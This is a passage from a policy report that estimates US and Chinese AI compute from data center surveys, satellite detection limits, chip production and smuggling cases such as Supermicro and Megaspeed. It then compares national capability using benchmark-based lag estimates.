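4. An Nvidia rack has 72 AI chips, so the site would hold about 155,000 of them. A Huawei system has 384, so the site would hold about 200,000.
5. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the Nvidia site has roughly 390,000 H100e. At 0.76 H100e per chip, the Huawei site has roughly 150,000.

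So a rival that knew the site's power exactly, but not who made the chips, could be wrong about its compute by a factor of 2.6. American sites also differ in compute per megawatt. In Epoch AI's survey, the data center that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, while Stargate Abilene has 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e. New Carlisle has about a quarter more power but a fifth less compute, because Amazon's own chips do fewer 8-bit calculations per unit of electricity than Nvidia's Blackwells.

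### SemiAnalysis's survey of China

Until recently, outsiders had no building-by-building count of Chinese data centers comparable to the American ones. SemiAnalysis published the main results of such a count in September 2026. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports more than 1,000 facilities belonging to over 60 operators, with a combined capacity of more than 24 GW. The firm's figure for the United States is 56 GW at the end of 2026. The Chinese total excludes about 20 GW of further projects with dates attached and another 30 GW or so that Chinese companies have announced.

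By this measure China has 43% as much data center capacity as the United States. It has only about 14% as much AI compute, based on Epoch AI's shares of world compute, which are about 10% for China and 72% for the United States. Using total data center power to measure standing in AI would therefore make China look about three times as strong, relative to the United States, as the chip data do.

Most data centers store files, host websites and process payments rather than run AI, and their servers contain few or no AI chips. SemiAnalysis's regional figures for data center capacity add up to about 111 GW worldwide, including China. Epoch AI's 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power. If that is 46% of the world's AI capacity, AI takes up about 34 GW of the 111.

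AI's share of data center capacity seems to be smaller still in China. At Horinger's rate of 480 H100e per megawatt, the 1.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate would need less than 4 GW, about a sixth of the capacity that SemiAnalysis counted. This is only a rough guide, since Chinese data centers hold a mixture of chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also suggests a smaller share, without relying on Horinger's rate. It uses Epoch AI's data on chip ownership to estimate that China has around 11% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts, while China's share of all data center capacity in SemiAnalysis's figures is about 22%.

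Empty space accounts for some of the difference. Chinese developers first built too many data centers designed to be rented in small portions to many customers. Everlyn and colleagues find that vacancy is now high even though space suitable for AI is scarce. A half-empty building designed for ordinary servers may not have the power or cooling that a cluster of AI chips needs.

Before this survey, published estimates of China's data center capacity differed by a factor of 15. Everlyn and colleagues describe why the market was hard to measure, but do not say how much each cause contributed to the spread. ByteDance, the largest tenant, is private and does not file annual reports with American regulators. Several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange. Most of the original documents are in Chinese.

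Differences in definition alone could produce a spread this large. Counting only the power needed for AI chips inside China might give a little under 4 GW, while counting every data center, finished or announced, would give about 74 GW, nearly 20 times as much. Smaller discrepancies arise from comparing IT power with the power of the whole facility, or the space tenants occupy with all the space developers have built.

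SemiAnalysis has removed some of this confusion, but outsiders cannot check its work as they can Epoch AI's. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the firm sells its data center model to companies rather than making it public. The published summary gives no error range for its 24 GW figure. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial reason to emphasize how unreliable the earlier estimates were, though the difficulties it lists are real.

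China does release some national totals. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites data presented at the 2025 China Computing Power Conference that put the country's AI capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025, or 788 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second on 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ of these per second, half its 8-bit speed, so the total equals roughly 800,000 H100s. The market researcher IDC expected it to pass the equivalent of a million H100s by the end of that year. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million is considerably higher. Growth, smuggled chips and differences in what each source counts could all contribute to the gap, but outsiders can't tell from a single national total which matters most.

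### What each side can see of the other

A Chinese analyst who wants to know how much computing power the United States has can start with American documents. Air permits list generators and turbines, and big cloud companies report their spending to shareholders. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* covers the whole world and is built partly from American-style public records. It lists property records, electricity use, satellite images and freedom of information requests as sources. Executives also announce the size of their companies' newest sites, often to impress investors.

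An American analyst studying China has fewer documents of this kind. GDS and VNET are the only Chinese data center landlords listed in the United States, and Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the two companies won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed from 2024 to 2026. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the country's completed capacity, nearly all of it rented. An analyst who relied on filings from listed companies would miss most of the market.

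Chinese power records offer partial substitutes. A provincial grid plan can show where officials expect a large new load, though it may not name the customer. State-owned companies generally buy equipment through public tenders, which can reveal what they intend to install, and the state telephone carriers own about a third of China's data center capacity. Private companies such as ByteDance can buy without publishing a tender. National investment figures are less useful because the more than $746 billion that China's grid companies plan to spend from 2026 to 2030 is for power lines for the whole economy.

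Chinese rules encourage data centers to use renewable power, which can also leave evidence because operators have to contract for the electricity or build plants to generate it. The energy company Envision is developing an 800 MW campus called Galaxy in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with its own wind farms and batteries. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that the company finished the first 120 MW in less than a year and that SemiAnalysis researchers visited in September 2026. Outsiders therefore know the site's location, planned size and power supply, but the report does not name the two internet companies that will use it. Wind farms rarely produce their maximum output, so their size is a poor guide to how much power the computers will use.

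The US Federal Reserve (2026) describes the Chinese figures in its charts of AI computing clusters as lower bounds, because the data cover only part of the country's infrastructure. It leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because it lacks information about Chinese projects through 2030, whereas the chart shows American plans years ahead. China's rivals may also have less warning of new capacity, since Chinese builders routinely complete a 100 MW facility in under 12 months.

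At least from public records, then, Beijing can infer Washington's standing in AI more easily than Washington can infer Beijing's. More effort could close some of this gap. SemiAnalysis, a private firm, offers its customers the names of tenants in individual Chinese buildings. An intelligence agency with Chinese-speaking analysts and its own satellites should be able to do at least as well.

Surveys of Chinese territory also leave out the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect the big Chinese internet companies to double their leased data center capacity overseas between 2026 and 2029, to about 4 GW, not counting hundreds of thousands of chips that they rent through Western cloud providers. A survey that sorts buildings by country would count all of this as other countries' capacity, because a building's location doesn't show whose models run inside it.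 For example, the DayOne Nusajaya campus in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100e in January 2026, more than Zhangbei and Horinger together.

### Sites too small to recognize

Satellites can reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 MW, which is enough for around 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten base this limit on a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers. It identified every data center above 10 MW in its test set and missed all four below that limit, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

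Larger data centers are easier to spot because they need more cooling. A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, but it typically needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with less than about 18,500 square meters of floor space have a cooling tower, so a tower beside such a small building stands out. A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and its electricity use is within the normal range for a commercial customer.

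This limit is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it rests on one study, and four missed sites are too few to determine it exactly. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to avoid detection. If a state were trying, Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could not be ruled out with full confidence.

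The detection limit depends on heat, so the amount of computing that fits below it depends on how efficient the chips are. At Horinger's efficiency, 10 MW of IT power supports about 4,800 H100e, compared with about 12,300 at Abilene's. As chips become more efficient, a site too small to recognize will be able to do more computing.

In practice, public surveys stop well above 10 MW. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centers below 100 MW, which together could hold significant compute. The gap between 10 and 100 MW probably exists mostly because nobody has yet done the work to fill it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which was probably too low because it missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. A government could examine even several thousand sites one by one. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000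 data centers above 0.1 MW, and these sit among millions of ordinary commercial buildings.

Missing a single small site hardly affects a comparison between countries. Ten thousand H100e are about 0.6% of ChinaTalk's figure for compute inside China and less than 0.1% of the American total. An agreement that restricts small clusters is harder to check. One treaty proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would require monitoring of any group of chips with the power of 16 H100s, which is hundreds of times below what a satellite can reliably find.

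### Chips without a known owner

Analysts know who owns most of the world's AI compute, even when they don't know where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million units with a named owner. They call these units chips, but their world total matches Epoch AI's total in H100 equivalents (H100e), so the units are almost certainly H100e. Epoch AI had located only 5.2 million H100e by the end of March 2026, which leaves at least 10.5 million with a named owner but no known site. Much of the compute missing from Epoch AI's survey belongs to companies such as Google and Microsoft, and nobody doubts that it exists.

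Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, 3.4 million are in a category called "Other", which excludes those attributed to Chinese companies. Epoch AI believes the most important owners in this group are smaller cloud providers that specialize in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, had 850 MW of active data center capacity. The group also includes companies that buy chips for their own use, national laboratories, and projects supported by governments outside the United States. These projects accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

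Most of these owners are missing from the dataset but not secret, and a more thorough search could identify many of them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that such a search would leave on the order of a million units unaccounted for, about 5% of the world total. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of a cluster hidden from outsiders.

A million H100e would make little difference to an estimate of American compute, which is around 14.5 million H100e if the United States has 72% of the total. But if the whole million were in China and missing from ChinaTalk's count, the estimate of compute inside China would rise by more than half, from 1.8 to 2.8 million H100e. The United States would still have about five times as much. The real increase would probably be smaller, because ChinaTalk's count already allows for smuggled chips, which are likely to be among the units whose owners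 are unknown.

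## What do chip sales, production estimates and smuggling cases reveal?

Site surveys have found less than half of the world's AI compute and a much smaller share of China's, so analysts also count chips where companies make or sell them. This works best for legal sales. Published estimates of Chinese chip production in 2025 differed by a factor of four, and the upper end of the most detailed smuggling estimate is more than five times the lower end.

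### Counting from the supply side

The two main parts of an AI chip are the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which supply data fast enough to keep the die busy. Few factories can make either part. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's dies, while Huawei now relies mostly on SMIC in China. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply Nvidia's HBM. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

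With so few suppliers, analysts can estimate the number of chips from a seller's revenue, or work out the largest number that the available parts allow:

Chips sold = revenue ÷ average price per chip

Maximum number of chips = parts available ÷ parts per chip

The revenue method suits Nvidia's legal sales to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American ban of April 2025. That fits ChinaTalk's count of 1.5 million H20s if each chip cost about $12,000. A 10% error in the price would change the count by about 10%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about smuggling.

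Legal sales can change quickly, though. Washington lifted the H20 ban in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip. That December, the Trump administration announced plans to approve sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a scenario in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so these chips alone would exceed the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company was starting up H200 production for Chinese customers (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

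### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, McGuire reports, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Three months later, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 Ascends for 2025, including 653,000 of the more powerful 910C, and judged the Commerce Department's figure far too low.

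At 0.76 H100 equivalents (H100e) per 910C, 200,000 chips would provide about 150,000 H100e, while SemiAnalysis's figure of 653,000 chips would provide about 500,000 H100e. The difference of about 350,000 H100e is roughly a fifth of all the compute that ChinaTalk estimates is in China.

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as Chinese production. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, by ordering them through another company. Engineers who took apart a 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory. A count of chips made entirely in China would exclude such a chip. Analysts can also confuse dies with finished chips. A 910C contains two dies and the older 910B contains one, so SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 chips would require about 1.46 million dies.

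McGuire attributes a much lower estimate to SemiAnalysis, 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. That is close to the number of chips the firm forecast Chinese-made memory could support in 2026, so McGuire may have mixed up the two years or used an older estimate. Commerce Department officials defending export controls had a reason to quote a low number, and their public figure may not be what American intelligence agencies believed.

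### Memory as the limiting part

Patel and colleagues concluded that HBM, not logic dies, limited Huawei's output. They calculated that Huawei could build more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every die SMIC could make. But they expected CXMT to produce only about two million HBM stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. A rival that watched only SMIC's factories would therefore have overestimated Huawei's potential output many times over.

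Foreign memory made up the shortfall. The United States announced HBM controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in between, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI has estimated how much of this stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026, in a comparison of Huawei and Nvidia:

1. Chinese companies had accumulated about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. If 80% went to Huawei, it had 10.4 million.
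2. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used them to make roughly 610,000 910Cs, with eight stacks each, and 300,000 910Bs, with four each. That is about 6.1 million stacks in working chips.
3. About a fifth of chips fail when the manufacturer joins the memory to the dies, so Huawei had actually used up 7.6 million stacks.
4. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

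The result is sensitive to the first step because it is the difference between two large numbers. If Huawei got 90% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would be enough for about 410,000 working chips, almost 50% more.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips. In the last column below, each chip in the new 950 series counts as about 0.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) and each 910C as 0.76.

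| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei could not make a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR around it and reserved the chip for a stage of running models that depends less on memory speed. So a production limit based on a scarce part holds only while engineers cannot do without it.

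Smuggled memory is the least certain entry in the table. Two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, publish their revenue every month, and analysts suspect that sudden increases came from illegal sales of HBM to China. Epoch AI counts revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. An extra $100 million would mean about 6.7 million gigabytes, enough for roughly 52,000 910Cs before any failures. Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative because the distributors' revenue could have risen for other reasons.

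Nvidia still has a clear lead over Huawei. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 chips to total 23 million H100 equivalents and Huawei's to total 880,000. Even at the ends of Epoch's intervals most favorable to Huawei, it would produce only 6% as much compute as Nvidia.

### Smuggling: counting the chips that leave

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two separate estimates, one of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains abroad and one of chips sold or passed on to users in China.

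The diversion estimate starts from criminal cases and investigative journalism covering 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI lists twelve cases with about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It leaves out attempts known to have failed, such as a $170 million order for 750 servers that, according to Gerut, collapsed because of a company's compliance checks. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. Two cases make up 89% of the total: one involving people linked to the American server maker Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and one involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000).

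The analysts then adjust the total in both directions:

Smuggled compute = alleged diversion × share that is true and reached China ÷ share of diversion that has come to light

Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. A simpler calculation with single values gives a similar estimate. If three quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the others reached China, the total is about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI also allows for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80%, which lowers the total to about 153,000.

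The last input is the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that journalists or investigators have discovered. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25%, or three undiscovered chips for every one discovered.

| Detection rate | Smuggled compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's own diversion estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing the detection rate alone reproduces almost all of that range. (The 10% and 80% are the ends of the range in Epoch AI's main text; a note to the report gives 10% to 60%.)

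Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI chose its median estimate partly by analogy with the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover earlier shipments. This seems reasonable, but there is little reason to think that 25% is closer to the truth than 15% or 40%. Two cases make up most of the known total, so a 25% rate would also mean that smugglers moved several more Supermicro-sized quantities undetected.

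Under this method, a new smuggling case can give analysts reasons both to raise and to lower their estimate. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). At the Supermicro case's ratio of compute to dollars, the servers would amount to about 17,000 H100e. If the shipments fell in 2024 or 2025 and analysts kept their assumed detection rate at 25%, their estimate would rise by more than 50,000 H100e. But the case would also be evidence that investigators find more than analysts had assumed, which is a reason to raise the detection rate and lower the estimate.

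Gerut quotes David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles export cases, as saying that most investigations take years to develop. By 2028, the known cases from 2025 will therefore probably account for a larger share of that year's smuggling than they do now.

### Smuggling: counting the chips on sale in China

Reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, so vendors can advertise and reporters can talk to them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by their sales:

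Smuggled chips = vendors × chips per vendor per year ÷ share of chips that pass through vendors

For 2024, the model assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Near the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000. If 82% of smuggled chips went through vendors, the total smuggled would be about 146,000. A few very large sellers could raise this considerably. The Financial Times reported that one, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of hardware while the H20 ban was in force in 2025, so the model allows for higher sales in that period.

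This method's weak point is its estimate of sales per vendor. The upper end of the range is almost 60 times the lower, and the vendors who gave reporters numbers had an interest in seeming well supplied. The model allows for sales being high or low across all vendors at once. If it treated each vendor's sales as unrelated, high and low guesses would cancel out and the total would look more certain than it is.

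The resale estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments list specific quantities for some of its cases. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions include a small chance of very large totals, and averaging random draws from the two raises the median.

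Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent. The estimates share some evidence, since five of the twelve diversion cases also appear on the resale side and Supermicro servers appear repeatedly in the Financial Times report on the Chinese market. The interval should therefore probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

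### How the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates compare

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate of how many chips were smuggled in 2024. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modeled two routes. On one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in other countries. On the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order large quantities directly from server makers and send on a portion.

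The CNAS researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure into 2025. The table's first column uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and the ChinaTalk figure for 2025. The single-year rows don't add up exactly to the total because all the figures are medians.

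| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total H100e, with 90% interval | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100 equivalents (H100e) but only 23% higher in number of chips. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about which types of chip were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which count for about 2.5 H100e each, whereas ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

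The similarity of the estimates is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its range for sales per vendor from CNAS. An error in that range would affect all three.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert AI servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw co-founded Supermicro, Chang was a sales manager at its Taiwan office, and Sun was a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion of servers, most of which went on to China. Supermicro is not a defendant.

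Prosecutors put a value on only part of what reached China, $510 million of servers in April and May 2025. Epoch AI converts that to about 29,000 of the 141,000 H100e in the case. Prosecutors also allege that the Southeast Asian company had no room to store or use the quantities it was buying, so Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the full $2.5 billion reached China.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. Constantin adds that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Ron Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). So one participant has admitted that the scheme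 existed, but prosecutors have not yet proved its size at trial. They may never need to, since a conspiracy conviction does not depend on an exact count of chips.

In a related case, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly forging documents to hide illegal server exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). The nine reportedly include an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees.

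The American indictment also alleges that the group deceived inspectors. In December 2025 Sun helped set out dummy servers for a Commerce Department officer who had come to check on equipment that was already in China. The group used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to the dummies. An inspector who only counted servers and read their labels would probably have found nothing wrong.

### The Megaspeed case

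Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, and that Nvidia had found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. They could be in China, but they could also have been in transit, in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI therefore allows for any number from zero to 50,000 having reached China.

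Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Anyone who read Megaspeed's public filings could tell that a new company had suddenly become a very large buyer, but not where its chips were.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, American and Singaporean officials inspected the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offenses related to suspected false declarations about servers,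 but they are still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, as Revell (2026) reports in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. Companies on this list cannot buy American AI chips without a license. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Malaysian officials are checking whether Megaspeed and its local affiliate re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

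Tom's Hardware reports in *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* that Megaspeed has announced an audit of its inventory. In the simple calculation with a 25% detection rate, the national estimate would fall from about 610,000 to 435,000 H100e if a credible audit found all 50,000 chips outside China. It would rise to about 790,000 if the audit proved that all of them went to China.

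The cases may also overlap. Reporter World's *Nvidia chip network* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Li Ming, a Chinese national facing fraud charges in Singapore, played a key role in Megaspeed's network. Epoch AI counts Li Ming's alleged 5,600 H100e as a separate case. Any double counting would be small, about 2% of the alleged total, but investigators would have found fewer independent networks than the list includes. The Singapore case expanded in November 2026, when prosecutors charged a fifth person, a company director, in connection with 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

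Serial numbers can provide firmer evidence than an estimate made by subtraction because they connect a machine in China to a particular sale. The Taiwanese company Gigabyte used them to trace servers reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Only the manufacturer could make that match, and someone had to find the servers first.

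### Chinese procurement contracts

Chinese procurement contracts record some purchases of restricted chips. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by the nonprofit research group C4ADS, covers contracts dated from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million. A state-owned telecommunications institute bought four Nvidia A100s for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two data center chips and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely.

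The 56 chips in the contracts are about 0.02% of the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2025. The contracts are more useful for showing who buys restricted chips and how. Regional resellers with no established right to sell Nvidia products handled many of the orders, and the chips were often a few items in a large mixed purchase. A contract does not show when a chip entered China, so a reseller could be selling A100s it stocked before the United States restricted them in October 2022. The contracts also leave out private companies, which are the buyers most likely to want thousands of chips but do not have to publish tenders.

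### Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

American export controls have generally let Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, as McGuire notes, but not own and operate the chips themselves. A rented chip in Malaysia appears in import records as Malaysian, and Epoch AI excludes such chips from its smuggling estimate. ChinaTalk's estimate of roughly a million H100 equivalents in data centers abroad is larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025.

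Many of the companies that rent out these chips are small cloud providers in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). So the Megaspeed chips that Nvidia did find may also have served Chinese customers, which would have been legal.

Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate leased 18 megawatts from the data center operator DayOne, which decided to end the lease after the Entity List decision. If all 18 megawatts were IT power for Blackwell chips, the site could hold chips equivalent to about 22,000 H100s. Neither the lease nor its end shows who was using the chips or where they will go next.

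A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this kind of renting. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) warns that Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand could suffer.

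The rule may widen the gap between what the American government knows and what the public can find out. Officials should learn more from license applications about who rents the chips, but the government generally keeps them confidential. Chinese customers who expect a refusal also have a new reason to rent through intermediaries, which would make their share of overseas compute harder for anyone to estimate.

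## What do released models and benchmark scores reveal about national capability?

Unlike chip counts, which indicate what a country's developers could build, released models show some of what they have built. In early December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best commercially available American model on one general scale. Other tests during the year put individual Chinese models two to eight months behind. These comparisons cannot include models that developers keep entirely to themselves, and a rival's estimate is most likely to be wrong about those models.

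### From scores to months

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, such as a few hundred software bugs for a model to repair. Models eventually solve nearly every task in a benchmark, after which it no longer separates good models from better ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* therefore divides the history of open-weight models into eras and judges each era by the benchmarks that mattered at the time. Other analysts merge many benchmarks into a single scale, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

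The US government has a similar scale. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American and foreign models, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula:

Probability that a model solves a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(task difficulty − model ability))

CAISI estimates the task difficulties and model abilities that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. A model gets more credit for solving a task that most other models fail. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve the task about 91% of the time.

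To turn a difference in scores into months, analysts look for the date when the leader first reached the follower's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The calculation for the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 runs as follows:

1. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 337. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, scores 368.
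2. The first proprietary model (one whose developer keeps the weights) to reach 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1.
3. From September 1 to December 3 is 93 days, or about three months.

The size of the gap depends on the end date. It was 52 days when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23, and 64 days when the company published the weights on November 4. It then grew by a day every day, although neither model had changed, and had reached 93 days by the day of the comparison. The 52-day figure measures how quickly Moonshot matched an American model, and the 93-day figure measures how old the best Chinese ability was on the day of the comparison.

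A lag in months is also a rough substitute for a gap in points, because the leading score rises only when somebody releases a better model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323 and is 177 days behind. Kimi is therefore 14 points and 84 days ahead of Ergo, but 31 points and only 93 days behind Fable 5.2. A slightly lower score would have barely changed Kimi's gap in points, though it could have added weeks to the gap in time by matching an earlier American release.

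Open-weight models are currently a reasonable stand-in for Chinese models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the leading American developers mostly don't release their weights. Ergo shows that the two groups are not the same. An open-weight comparison would also miss a Chinese company's best model if the company kept it closed.

### Why the published gaps range from two months to eight

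Estimates of the lag differ widely even for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) used Raschka's method with another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index. On that scale, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro matched an American model only 2.2 months older. But CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

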